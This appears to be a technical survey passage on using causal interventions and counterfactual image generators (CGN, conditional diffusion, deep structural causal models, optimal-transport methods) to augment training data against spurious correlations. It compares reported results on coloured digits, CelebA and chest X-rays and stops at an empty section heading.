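The argument fails if shape itself affects colour, as in the workbook that prints 1s in red and 7s in green with 5% misprints. Randomly drawn digits still come out in the matching colour 95% of the time, which again gives 475 red 1s, 25 green 1s, 25 red 7s and 475 green 7s. Randomising the ink instead gives 250 of each combination.

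The opposite happens if colour affects shape, for example because a pupil who picks up a red pen usually decides to write a 1. Randomising the digits then removes the match between colour and digit, but randomising the pens does not.

The ink can also have a mixture of causes. Suppose the workbook determines it on 60% of the sheets, the writer's usual pen on 30%, and chance on 10%. The ink always matches in the first two cases and half the time in the third, so the overall match rate is 60% + 30% + 5% = 95%. After do(Z0), the writer's pen matches only half the time, so the rate falls to 60% + 15% + 5% = 80%.

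| Source of the match | As collected | do(Z0) | do(colour) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer affects shape and colour | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape affects colour | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Colour affects shape | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Workbook, writer and chance | 95% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

The first column is the same in every row, so counting colours and digits is not enough to decide which intervention to use. Intervening on both works in all four cases, which is the main argument for doing so even though it takes more work.

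Keeping the effects of the causal factor is sometimes right. Ripeness turns a banana yellow, and a classifier of ripeness should use the colour because the link will hold in new photographs. The graph has the same arrow for the workbook's colours, but those will disappear with the next edition, so the choice depends on whether the mechanism will persist. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly argues that the correct independence condition for a training penalty depends on whether the attribute's relationship with the label is causal, confounded or selected. In medical images, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) found that following the causal graph when changing a variable gave the best or nearly the best results in all cases, while two alternatives each failed for some interventions.

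The standard benchmarks contain the problematic arrow. For the coloured digits that Sauer and Geiger used, a program assigns one colour to each class and then draws each image's colour from a narrow distribution around it. The digit therefore determines the colour, and rerunning the program with random digits would leave the correlation intact. Reddy and colleagues also started from existing MNIST digits, so their program presumably chose the colour after the digit. Their generators can still help because they learn from images in which colour is independent of the digit, but this also removes the arrow from digit to colour, which do(Z0) leaves in place.

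### Counterfactual Generative Networks

Sauer and Geiger's generator, the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN), assembles an image from three parts:

x := m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b

The mask m is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere, f is a picture filled with the object's texture, and b is the background. As before, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The formula is fixed, and only the three networks that produce m, f and b are trained.

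On ImageNet, each network starts as a copy of BigGAN. During training, all three receive the same class and the same noise, and the assembled picture has to resemble the one that the original BigGAN makes from them. This alone wouldn't separate the parts, since the mask could cover the whole picture and the texture network could draw everything. Each network therefore has its own additional objective:

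- The shape network has to produce a nearly black-and-white mask that covers between 10% and 90% of the picture. A pretrained network for finding conspicuous objects supplies the first version.
- The texture network has to match a grid of 36 small patches taken from inside the object. The grid keeps local details such as fur but loses the object's outline.
- The background network has to make the object-finding network detect as little as possible, so the object gradually shrinks and the scenery fills its place.

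After training, each network gets its own class and noise. The 1,000 ImageNet classes allow 1,000³, or a billion, class combinations. A classifier with three output heads then learns to predict the classes of the shape, texture and background separately. Reusing one noise sample with several classes worked better than drawing new noise for every image, perhaps because the classifier can detect what stays the same.

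#### Results on digits

The digit experiments had three versions: coloured ink, coloured ink and background, and "Wildlife" digits with striped textures on veined backgrounds. Colour or texture almost completely determined the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments for *Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*. The table gives test accuracy.

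| Training images | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary GAN samples | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Original and CGN images, repeated | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| CGN images only, repeated | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |

The network generated combinations that never occurred in its training data. It could do this because its fixed structure already separates an outline from what fills it, and so supplies information that a perfectly correlated dataset lacks. On digits, for example, the texture network cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, so it can't draw a digit.

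The repeated results agree well except on Wildlife, where adding the original images lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. Bagad and colleagues noticed that the paper seems to describe training on both kinds of image, while the published code uses only generated ones, so the 81.4% from generated images alone may be the fairer comparison with 85.7%. A plausible cause of the drop is that a classifier can use texture for the original images and shape for the generated ones, and the test images look more like the originals.

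The generator was also harder to train than the paper suggests. When Bagad and colleagues trained it from scratch, some digit masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border, so they used its published weights for the table. Classifier accuracy depended strongly on how many of the ten digit masks did not collapse. Penalising white pixels near the edge largely solved the problem, and accuracy on coloured digits then averaged 89.8%.

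#### Results on photographs

One test uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. An ordinary ImageNet classifier gave the shape's class in 21% of its answers, compared with 55% for the CGN-trained shape head and 17% for the texture head. With CGN training, top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

Another test places objects on new backgrounds, taken from images of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two cases measures how much the model relies on the background.

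| Training images | Same-class background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |

The difference between accuracy on same-class backgrounds and on random backgrounds fell by 4 points, but 2.8 of those points came from lower accuracy on same-class backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. The classifier's final answer averages all three heads, including the one that learned to recognise backgrounds, which could explain part of the remaining difference.

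Bagad and colleagues found that their version did worse than a standard ResNet-50 on three other robustness tests. On sketches, for example, its accuracy was 11.8%, against 24.1% for the ResNet-50. They had fine-tuned their version on a small subset of ImageNet, and it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs (56.8% against 75.6%), so these results are weak evidence against the method, but they don't show general robustness either.

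#### The cost of a fixed set of factors

Dividing an image into shape, texture and background suits a photograph of one object. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the division breaks down in scenes with several objects and in medical images without a clear foreground. It doesn't suit attributes like hair colour and gender either. Even for digits, line thickness belongs to the mask, so if all 1s are thin in training, choosing the class "1" for the shape network produces a thin 1. Randomising all three parts doesn't remove this correlation between digit and thickness.

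Learning every part also takes time. On digits, Reddy and colleagues measured 103 to 111 minutes for CGN and 1 to 3 minutes for their modified CycleGAN. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, calls CGN computationally demanding and not generalisable. Whether it is demanding depends on what it is compared with, since Sauer and Geiger trained the ImageNet version on one graphics card in 12 hours, and Bagad and colleagues needed about 20. The lack of generalisability is more serious, because a new kind of factor needs a new network and a new way to combine the parts.

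The method can also work without assuming that shape is the causal factor. Sauer and Geiger used CGN images to train separate classifiers for shape, ink colour and background colour, then tested each on data where colours matched the digit 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. As the correlation increased, the shape classifier's accuracy stayed at 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82% to 90%. Choosing the classifier with the most stable accuracy identified shape as the causal factor, whereas choosing the most accurate one on fully correlated data would have selected background colour. This test requires data with different levels of correlation, and it assumes that the causal factor is one of the three.

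### Combinations that the data lack

A generator with separate inputs for digit and colour could also be used to intervene on both, by sampling the two inputs independently and generating each combination equally often. Whether the images match the inputs depends on the generator's training data.

*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with diffusion models on coloured digits. When every combination was equally common in training, 99.98% of the generated images had the requested digit and colour. The figure was the same when all combinations occurred but some were rarer. When some combinations never occurred, it fell to 33.14%.

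Rare examples can therefore be enough if the generator receives both factors as inputs. This qualifies Reddy and colleagues' statement that conditional generators need unconfounded data. The generator needs examples of the unusual combinations, but the usual ones can stay in the training data. Very rare combinations may still be a problem, as with the 25 green 1s.

For missing combinations, Gaudi and colleagues add an assumption about how factors combine. A diffusion model learns a score s, the direction in which to change the pixels to make an image more probable. If digit and colour are independent given the image, the scores satisfy

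s(x | digit, colour) = s(x | digit) + s(x | colour) − s(x)

CoInD penalises the squared difference between the two sides during training. The model can then combine what it learned about a digit from some images with what it learned about a colour from others. Like CGN's fixed formula, the penalty replaces missing data with an assumption. It isn't limited to shape, texture and background, but it requires labels for every factor.

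A companion paper, *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), removed all blond women from CelebA's training set. It then generated 20,000 images, split equally among the four combinations of hair colour and gender, and trained a hair-colour classifier only on those images.

| Training images | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, ordinary training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
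| Standard diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

The best method that used only real images reached 73.3% accuracy on the worst group and 93.0% overall. The penalty thus improves robustness but lowers overall accuracy. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between independence and image fidelity.

### Comparing the interventions on common datasets

Reddy and colleagues compared all four interventions on CelebA and on their three MNIST sets with a 95% match: coloured (ink only), double-coloured (ink and background) and Wildlife (textures instead of colours). They trained a small convolutional network on each augmented dataset.

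Several baselines used no new images. One trained only on the uncorrelated examples, and another added copies of them to the original data. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a predictor that works equally well across training environments. The conditional generators were a diffusion model, a GAN and two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress images into a code and reconstruct them.

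| Intervention | Method | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife | CelebA, hair | CelebA, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 69.76% | 50.06% | 41.76% | 91.21% | 80.94% |
| None | Uncorrelated examples only | 64.91% | 48.85% | 43.98% | 83.02% | 88.49% |
| None | Uncorrelated examples copied | 75.35% | 57.40% | 45.47% | 92.61% | 83.12% |
| None | GroupDRO | 61.70% | 66.70% | 22.20% | 78.30% | 77.10% |
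| None | IRM | 55.25% | 49.71% | 50.26% | 66.85% | 68.18% |
| do(X) | AugMix | 73.04% | 54.11% | 36.58% | 91.12% | 80.26% |
| do(X) | CutMix | 43.68% | 31.97% | 16.59% | 91.14% | 79.29% |
| do(Z0, Z_cnf) | CGN | 42.15% | 47.50% | 43.84% | 72.86% | 74.52% |
| do(Z_cnf) | CycleGAN | 68.81% | 46.27% | 34.67% | 90.52% | 82.35% |
| do(Z0) | Conditional VAE | 69.33% | 51.58% | 31.88% | 91.33% | 81.71% |
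| do(Z0) | Conditional β-VAE | 70.27% | 52.25% | 32.19% | 91.24% | 80.03% |
| do(Z0) | Conditional GAN | 61.30% | 40.99% | 17.50% | 90.76% | 80.13% |
| do(Z0) | Conditional diffusion | 80.34% | 73.79% | 62.72% | 94.73% | 87.36% |

Conditional diffusion was best on the first four tasks. On double-coloured digits it beat ordinary training by almost 24 points and CutMix by almost 42.

These numbers don't establish that do(Z0) is the best intervention, because the results also depend heavily on the generator. With a conditional GAN, do(Z0) did worse than ordinary training on all five tasks, losing 24 points on Wildlife. The two VAEs never gained more than about 2 points on any digit set and lost about 10 on Wildlife. Changing only the generator moved the Wildlife score by 45 points.

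Only do(Z0) used a diffusion model. The other two factor interventions each used one GAN-based method. A fairer test would train one diffusion model with digit, colours and thickness as inputs, then sample from it under each of the three factor interventions. With the same generator in every case, any remaining difference would come from the choice of factors.

The conditional generators also learned from the uncorrelated examples, about 5% of the digit images, which someone had to identify first. Ordinary training, AugMix and CutMix didn't use this information, so copying the same examples is the more informative baseline. Diffusion beat copying by 5 points on coloured digits, 16 on double-coloured digits, 17 on Wildlife and 2 on hair colour. This is good evidence that a strong generator makes better use of a few uncorrelated images than copying does, but that claim is narrower than the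 one about interventions.

Thickness complicates even that interpretation. It was random in the test images, but in the training images the digits 0 to 4 were always thin and 5 to 9 always thick, even among the images that Reddy and colleagues call unconfounded. The generators had no example of a thick 1, so their images probably kept this correlation. A classifier could use thickness to choose between the two groups and shape to identify the digit within a group. It would be right on every training image but only about half of the test images. Diffusion's classifier scored 80% on coloured digits, so it didn't rely entirely on this rule.

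The results for pixel operations are also mixed. AugMix outperformed ordinary training by 3 points on coloured digits and 4 points on double-coloured digits, although the paper describes it as inferior.

Some rows may come from an older set-up. The digit scores and standard deviations for CGN and IRM are identical to those in Reddy and colleagues' 2022 paper, as is the conditional GAN's 17.50%. In that paper, ordinary training scored only 46.41%, 43.31% and 28.28% on the three digit sets. Against those baselines, CGN was 4 points worse on coloured digits but 4 points better on double-coloured digits and almost 16 better on Wildlife. How intervening on all factors compares with ordinary training therefore depends on which baseline belongs with the CGN scores.

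CGN's low scores may also reflect failed training. Reddy and colleagues report that CGN couldn't capture the shape of very thin digits, and Bagad and colleagues found that collapsed masks lower classifier accuracy even on normal digits.

The smiling task is a harder test of the spurious correlation in CelebA. Most women in the training set smiled and most men didn't, and the test set reversed this. A classifier that used gender alone would score 86% in training and 11% in testing. Diffusion augmentation reached 87.36%, but training only on the uncorrelated images was slightly better, at 88.49%. There were at least 3,000 uncorrelated images for each combination of gender and expression, apparently enough to make generating more unnecessary.

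The 2022 paper reports even higher scores for changing the digit itself. With 10,000 to 15,000 added images, the modified CycleGAN reached 65.57% on coloured digits, 92.41% on double-coloured digits and 77.72% on Wildlife. The last two exceed the diffusion results, although the baseline was lower. The 2023 comparison does not include this method. Accuracy was also 27 points higher with a second spurious colour, for unclear reasons, so confounding can't be the only thing that determines these scores.

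That paper's CelebA result is much weaker evidence. The researchers added 10,000 generated images of blond men and tested hair-colour classification only on blond men, where accuracy rose from 70.64% to 79.56%. A classifier that always answered "blond" would score 100% on this test. Every added image had the label "blond", so any visible flaw in the generated images could help a classifier predict that label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) addresses this problem by choosing edited images that make the dataset more balanced while keeping editing marks as unrelated to the label as possible. For do(Z0), choosing the new labels at random would make the generator's flaws equally common in both classes, unless it renders one class worse than the other.

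## Generating counterfactuals of individual images

A conditional generator given "7" and "green" draws some green 7. The counterfactual of a particular red 7 must be the same 7 in green, with its slant and other details unchanged. Pearl's procedure computes it in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

### One digit, step by step

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, test the procedure on handwritten digits that come from a known program, in which thicker digits are brighter:

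t := 0.5 + ε_T

i := 64 + 191 σ(0.5 ε_I + 2t − 5)

x := the MNIST digit ε_X, redrawn with thickness t and intensity i

The three ε terms are independent noise, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has thickness 2.5 and intensity 180. To find out how it would have looked with thickness 3.5:

1. **Abduction** infers the noise from the image. Solving the second line gives ε_I ≈ 0.87. The digit is brighter than usual for its thickness, since with ε_I = 0 its intensity would be about 160.
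2. **Action** replaces the first line with t := 3.5 and leaves the others alone.
3. **Prediction** reruns the program with the inferred noise. The intensity rises to about 240, and the third line redraws the same digit with the new thickness and intensity.

A new digit of thickness 3.5 with ε_I = 0 would have an intensity of about 232. The counterfactual is brighter than that because the original was brighter than usual. Setting the intensity to 240 instead leaves the thickness at 2.5, because no arrow runs from intensity to thickness.

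Sometimes several noise values fit the same image. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over them, and the counterfactual is random too.

### From counterfactuals to an interventional dataset

Pawlowski and colleagues describe the difference between interventions and counterfactuals in terms of the noise. An intervention on a population draws it from its overall distribution p(ε), while a counterfactual draws it from p(ε | x), the distribution given one observed image. Averaging over all images turns the second into the first:

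Σ_x p(ε | x) p(x) = p(ε)

If we pick images at random, infer the noise of each, apply the same intervention to all of them and regenerate them, the results follow the interventional distribution. For example, turning all 1,000 red and green digits green gives 500 green 1s and 500 green 7s, matching the distribution under do(Z1 = green).

The new value must be chosen independently of the image. Giving every digit the other colour breaks this rule, because the new colour then depends on the original one. The images must also be representative. Counterfactuals of only the 25 red 7s, for example, don't show how 1s would look in green.

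### Deep structural causal models

The program that produced a photograph is unknown, so a deep structural causal model replaces each line of it with a neural network learned from data. Pawlowski and colleagues assume that the graph is known, that there are no hidden confounders, and that the dataset records every variable.

For single numbers such as thickness, they use normalising flows, which are invertible networks. A flow computes x = f(ε; parents), so abduction recovers ε by running the flow backwards.

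For images, a flow would be expensive because every intermediate step needs as many dimensions as the image. Pawlowski and colleagues use a variational autoencoder instead. Its encoder infers a short code z from the image, and its decoder computes an expected value μ(z, parents) for each pixel. The gap between the actual image and the decoder's output counts as low-level noise. In their experiments, keeping both kinds of noise gives a simple formula:

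counterfactual = x + μ(z, new parents) − μ(z, old parents)

The counterfactual is the original image plus the difference between two decoder outputs. It therefore keeps details that the decoder alone would blur, but it also keeps any trace of the old factor that the decoder has not learned to reproduce.

Because the program that generates the digits is known, Pawlowski and colleagues could compare the networks' counterfactuals with the true ones. When they increased thickness by 2, the average pixel error was 17.6 for a model with the correct graph and 31.8 for a model without the arrow from thickness to intensity, which made the digits thicker but no brighter. A model in which neither variable affected the image left it unchanged and had an error of 41.6.

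Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans, with age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the brain) as the other variables. Raising the age made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller, while the pattern of folds stayed the same. No true counterfactual exists to check this against, so they suggest using a second scan of the same person a few years later as an approximation.

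### Inversion to noise and semantic abduction

Diffusion models produce sharper images than variational autoencoders. Their usual sampling procedure adds fresh noise at each step, but a deterministic version called DDIM can also run in reverse. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use it as follows:

1. Run the model backwards from the image, using the image's original attributes, to obtain a noise map.
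2. Change an attribute and compute the effects on the attributes downstream of it.
3. Run the model forwards from the same noise map with the new attributes.

The first step is called inversion. It is also called spatial abduction, because the noise map is laid out like the image and records much of its structure. Spatial abduction doesn't reliably preserve higher-level properties, such as the shape of a face. Semantic abduction adds an encoder that summarises the image in a code, which the model receives at every step of both runs.

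Diffusion models also tend to ignore the requested attributes. A common remedy, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates their influence on the model's estimate of the noise in the image:

guided estimate = estimate without attributes + ω × (estimate with attributes − estimate without)

Setting ω = 1 gives ordinary generation, and a larger ω gives the attributes more weight. Rasal and colleagues measured the effect of ω when changing one digit into another. "Changed" is the share of edited images that a classifier recognised as the new digit. "Error" is the pixel error, multiplied by 100, when the method regenerated an image without changing any attributes.

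| Guidance ω | Changed, spatial | Error, spatial | Changed, semantic | Error, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.56 | 83.0% | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.02 | 97.7% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.29 | 99.8% | 2.17 |

Stronger guidance makes the intended change more reliable but preserves less of the original. For augmentation that intervenes on the causal factor, the success rate (the first column of each pair) matters more, because a rate of 83% means about one label in six is wrong. Losing the original writer's slant would do less damage, since the training set doesn't need that particular slant. An earlier method, DiffSCM, succeeded only 17% of the time in a similar test.

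Adding a smile to a face image sometimes also removed the person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues reduced this by giving the model four more attributes (gender, lipstick, baldness and hats) and holding them fixed. Separating correlated attributes this way requires a label for each one.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) applies the same three steps to Stable Diffusion without retraining it. A small added network feeds the attributes into the model, and each attribute has its own equation, which computes it from its parents plus noise. Changing a person's gender can then also change their beard or baldness, whereas an ordinary edit would change only the gender.

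### Three ways to treat the other variables

Whether a beard should change along with gender is a question about the graph, and generators need some rule for it. *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, by Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, compares three rules. In their example, age affects whether a patient has pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and both affect lung volume. Suppose someone edits a healthy patient's X-ray to show effusion:

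- Deterministic conditioning holds the patient's age and lung volume fixed.
- Undirected conditioning draws both from their distribution among people with effusion, so the patient also becomes older on average.
- Causal conditioning follows the arrows. The lungs shrink, but the age stays the same, because effusion doesn't make anyone older.

Undirected conditioning therefore treats a variable that was set as if it had been observed. For example, if one writer usually uses red, handing someone a red pen would wrongly count as evidence that they are that writer.

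#### Four graphs for coloured digits

Ibrahim and colleagues first tested the rules on coloured digits with up to five variables: digit, thickness, intensity, foreground colour and background colour. They generated data from four graphs. In one, the digit determined both colours. In the others, three variables influenced one another in a fixed order:

- thickness, intensity, foreground colour
- digit, background colour, foreground colour
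- digit, thickness, foreground colour

For each rule and dataset, they trained a generator, changed one variable, and measured the other variables in the resulting images. The scores are log-likelihoods under the true graph, so higher is better.

| Graph | Variable changed | Variable measured | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit determines both colours | Digit | Foreground | −2.56 | −1.52 | −1.51 |
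| Digit determines both colours | Foreground | Background | −1.15 | −2.12 | −1.14 |
| Digit, background, foreground | Background | Foreground | −2.61 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Digit, thickness, foreground | Thickness | Foreground | −2.24 | −1.28 | −1.27 |
| Digit, thickness, foreground | Foreground | Thickness | −2.75 | −5.30 | −2.73 |

Deterministic conditioning fails when the measured variable is downstream of the change, and undirected conditioning fails when it isn't. Causal conditioning is best or nearly tied for best in every row. This result is partly built in, because the scores come from the same graph that the causal generator received, so the experiment mainly confirms that the generator works as specified.

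Ibrahim and colleagues then gave the causal generator a wrong graph by reversing all its arrows, while keeping the data in which thickness comes first and foreground colour last. Causal conditioning now matched the worse of the other two rules in each case. Changing the thickness wrongly left everything else fixed, as under the deterministic rule, and changing the foreground colour wrongly altered the thickness, as under the undirected rule. They therefore suggest that one of the simpler rules may be better for someone who is unsure of the graph.

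#### Rebalancing chest X-rays

In the main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues used 187,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They assumed the graph with age, effusion and lung volume. Age and effusion are correlated in the data (patients with effusion were 63.1 years old on average and the others 58.7), but the direction of the arrow between them rests on clinical evidence.

They then created a spurious correlation between effusion and sex, which was not connected to the other variables in their graph. At a bias level of 95%, 95% of the men in the training set were healthy and 95% of the women had effusion. Each generator was trained on this biased set and added one image per real image with the proportions reversed, so that 5% of the generated men were healthy. In the combined set, half of each sex was healthy. The same design reduced the mutual information to zero for the red and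 green digits, and it has the same weakness here, because sex still predicts the disease once it is known whether an image is real or generated.

The generators either edited a real X-ray to produce a counterfactual or drew the attributes and internal code from scratch to produce a new sample. Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the share of images with recorded attributes from 100% down to 1%, and the generators estimated the missing values.

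The table gives the AUC of effusion classifiers on unbiased test images. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random image with effusion higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 50%. The rows for full and 1% labels average results over the bias levels from 50% to 95%, and the last row averages all 21 settings.

| Labels | No augmentation | Counterfactuals: deterministic | undirected | causal | Fresh samples: deterministic | undirected | causal |
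|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| 1% | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| All settings | 78.9 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

With full labels, the three rules differ little, and so do the two ways of making images. With few labels, the rules that use a graph are clearly better than deterministic conditioning. But undirected and causal conditioning differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, so these results show a benefit from knowing which variables are related, not from knowing the arrows' direction. This is unsurprising because the correlation to be removed involved sex, which the graph left unconnected.

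Freshly sampled images do better than counterfactuals when labels are scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the samples' greater diversity, because each counterfactual is a variation on one existing labelled image. Counterfactuals do slightly better with full labels, possibly because they were more realistic by most of the paper's measures.

#### Missing combinations

At a bias level of 100%, every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had effusion. The classifier without augmentation scored 50.3, and no method did better than about 53, even with full labels.

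A likely explanation is that the generators' training data included no men with effusion. Let s be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be 1 for effusion and 0 for healthy, and suppose that some feature of the image is as + bp. In the training data s always equals p, so the feature is 0 for healthy men and a + b for women with effusion. The data therefore determine only the sum a + b. For a man with effusion the feature should be b, but any value of b fits the data if a makes up the difference. The generator therefore cannot separate the visible effects of the disease from those of the patient's sex.

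Pawlowski and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals could supply "novel combinations of attributes" for data augmentation. A causal graph over the attributes isn't enough to generate unseen combinations, because it doesn't specify how each attribute looks in an image. The earlier methods that did generate them added an assumption about appearance, such as Sauer and Geiger's fixed formula for combining shape and texture. At a bias level of 95%, where a few examples of the rare combinations remain, causal counterfactuals with full labels raised the AUC from 81.8 to 84.3.

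#### Fairness across ages

The direction of the arrows mattered more for fairness. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the classifier's AUC across five age groups, although the augmentation was meant to correct only the imbalance between the sexes. They trained on CheXpert with 10% of the labels and tested on MIMIC, another collection of chest X-rays. Without augmentation, the AUC differed by 8.7 points between the best and worst age groups.

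| Images added | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 6.2 points | 7.7 points | 6.7 points |
| Fresh samples | 5.5 points | 7.0 points | 5.2 points |

Undirected conditioning helped least because it set the patient's age according to the disease. In its counterfactuals, healthy patients were mostly young and sick ones mostly old, which strengthened an existing correlation. On the original X-rays, changing the effusion altered the apparent age by 9.7 years on average with undirected conditioning, compared with 3.5 for deterministic and 3.8 for causal. Deterministic conditioning did about as well as causal on fairness, so the benefit came from leaving age unchanged, which doesn't require knowing the rest of the graph.

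### What the data cannot determine

Even with the correct graph and unlimited data, two models can disagree about what would have happened to an individual. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, give an example with one coin toss and one noise variable, which fits pens and strokes. A coin toss picks a thin pen (0) or a thick one (1), and the writer's pressure is uniform between 0 and 1. The width of the stroke in millimetres follows one of these rules:

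| Model | Thin pen | Thick pen | A 0.8 mm stroke, had the pen been thick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pressure | 1 + pressure | 1.8 mm |
| B | pressure | 2 − pressure | 1.2 mm |

Both models produce widths spread evenly from 0 to 1 mm with the thin pen and from 1 to 2 mm with the thick one. They fit the data equally well but give different counterfactuals. A randomised experiment wouldn't distinguish them, because a coin toss already picks the pen. A counterfactual is identifiable only if all models that fit the data and satisfy the stated assumptions give the same answer.

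The disagreement is often harmless for augmentation. When a whole set of thin strokes is converted to thick ones, both models give widths spread evenly from 1 to 2 mm, as the averaging result requires. The individual strokes matter if the label depends on something that the model treats as noise. Suppose model A is true and the label is "pressed hard", meaning a pressure above 0.5. Model B would give this label to thick strokes narrower than 1.5 mm, and the label would be wrong for all of them.

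#### Invertible and monotone mechanisms

We can settle the question by assuming that the width always increases with the noise, whichever pen the writer uses. This excludes model B. A stroke at the 80th percentile for thin pens must then also be at the 80th percentile for thick pens, which is 1.8 mm. If the width always decreases with the noise, the inferred noise is different but the answer is the same, so the counterfactual can be identifiable even when the noise isn't.

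According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah proved in 2023 that counterfactuals are identifiable for invertible mechanisms in three situations:

- The variable is a single number, the mechanism is strictly monotone in the noise, and there is no hidden confounding.
- The variable is a single number with hidden confounding, but an instrumental variable is available and the mechanism is monotone.
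- The variable has any number of dimensions, and the data include variables that block all back-door paths. These variables must also affect the noise strongly enough.

Without such extra variables, invertibility isn't enough to determine an image's counterfactuals. Suppose the noise is a digit's position relative to the centre of the page, and all directions are equally likely. A mechanism could move green digits to the opposite side of the centre. It would be invertible, and the distribution of positions for each colour would stay the same. But changing a red digit at the top of the page to green would also move it to the bottom.

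De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues exclude such cases by using optimal transport. Among all maps that turn the noise distribution into the right distribution of images, they choose the one with the smallest average squared distance between each noise vector and its image. Under certain conditions there is exactly one such map, and it is monotone in a sense that extends to many dimensions:

(f(u1) − f(u2)) · (u1 − u2) ≥ 0

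The conditions include no hidden confounding, as many noise variables as pixels, and smooth enough distributions. The main theorem also fixes the noise as uniform on a cube. Within this class of models, the counterfactual is unique. But we have to assume that the true map is the one with the smallest distance, because the data can't show this.

The theorem also states that the map from originals to counterfactuals is monotone, which would preserve the order of individuals, but this requires a further condition, mentioned in an appendix. As a counterexample without that condition, suppose the mechanism multiplies two-dimensional noise by the matrix (1, 0; 0, 10) before the intervention and by (1, 0.9; 0.9, 1) after it. Both are optimal transport maps, but two originals that differ by (1, −3) have counterfactuals that differ by (0.73, 0.6), which reverses their order in the second coordinate.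 The counterfactuals are still unique.

#### Ellipses and X-rays

In a test with known answers, a network was given an ellipse's angle and one point on it, and had to generate the rest. With no hidden confounding, the 2023 method had an average error of 607%. The new method reduced this to 0.8%, but a similar model without optimal transport reached 2.3% with enough steps. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on optimal transport, the part of the method that the theorem covers.

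De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used chest X-rays from MIMIC to check whether a classifier could recognise a patient's recorded race as well in the counterfactuals as in real images. The difference in AUC was 0.1 to 1.2 points, compared with 8.6 to 16.0 for an earlier method. They warn that such scores don't establish that the counterfactuals are correct. In the pen example, models A and B would both get perfect scores.

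### Attribute amplification

Guidance is one cause of attribute amplification, the exaggeration of properties that an edit should preserve. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace this to the single weight ω. When someone asks for a smile, the generator receives the whole list of attributes, such as smiling, male and young, and guidance strengthens all of them. In effect it favours each image x in proportion to

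p(x) × p(all attributes | x)^ω

Suppose two candidate images differ only in how male they look, with probabilities of being male of 0.9 and 0.6. The first is 1.5 times as likely to appear as the second when ω = 1, and 3.4 times as likely when ω = 3. An edit meant to change only the smile therefore also makes men look more stereotypically male.

Factored guidance uses two weights:

p(x) × p(affected attributes | x)^ω1 × p(other attributes | x)^ω2

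The affected attributes are the one the user changes and everything downstream of it. A high ω1 makes the change visible, while ω2 can stay at 1. The generator doesn't need retraining, but the user has to know which attributes belong in which group. The formula also assumes that the two groups are independent given the partly denoised image, so strongly entangled attributes should stay in the same group.

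Xia and colleagues measured amplification as the increase in a classifier's AUC for an attribute. When they changed the patient's sex in MIMIC X-rays, the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance and by 0.6 with factored guidance. The AUC for sex rose by 7.6 points with factored guidance, so the intended change remained effective.

In a set of mammograms, changing the breast density with ordinary guidance also added or emphasised circular skin markers, which radiology staff stick on before the scan. Adding such images to a training set could teach a classifier to associate the markers with density. Factored guidance left the markers unchanged in the example the paper shows.

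### Editing without inversion

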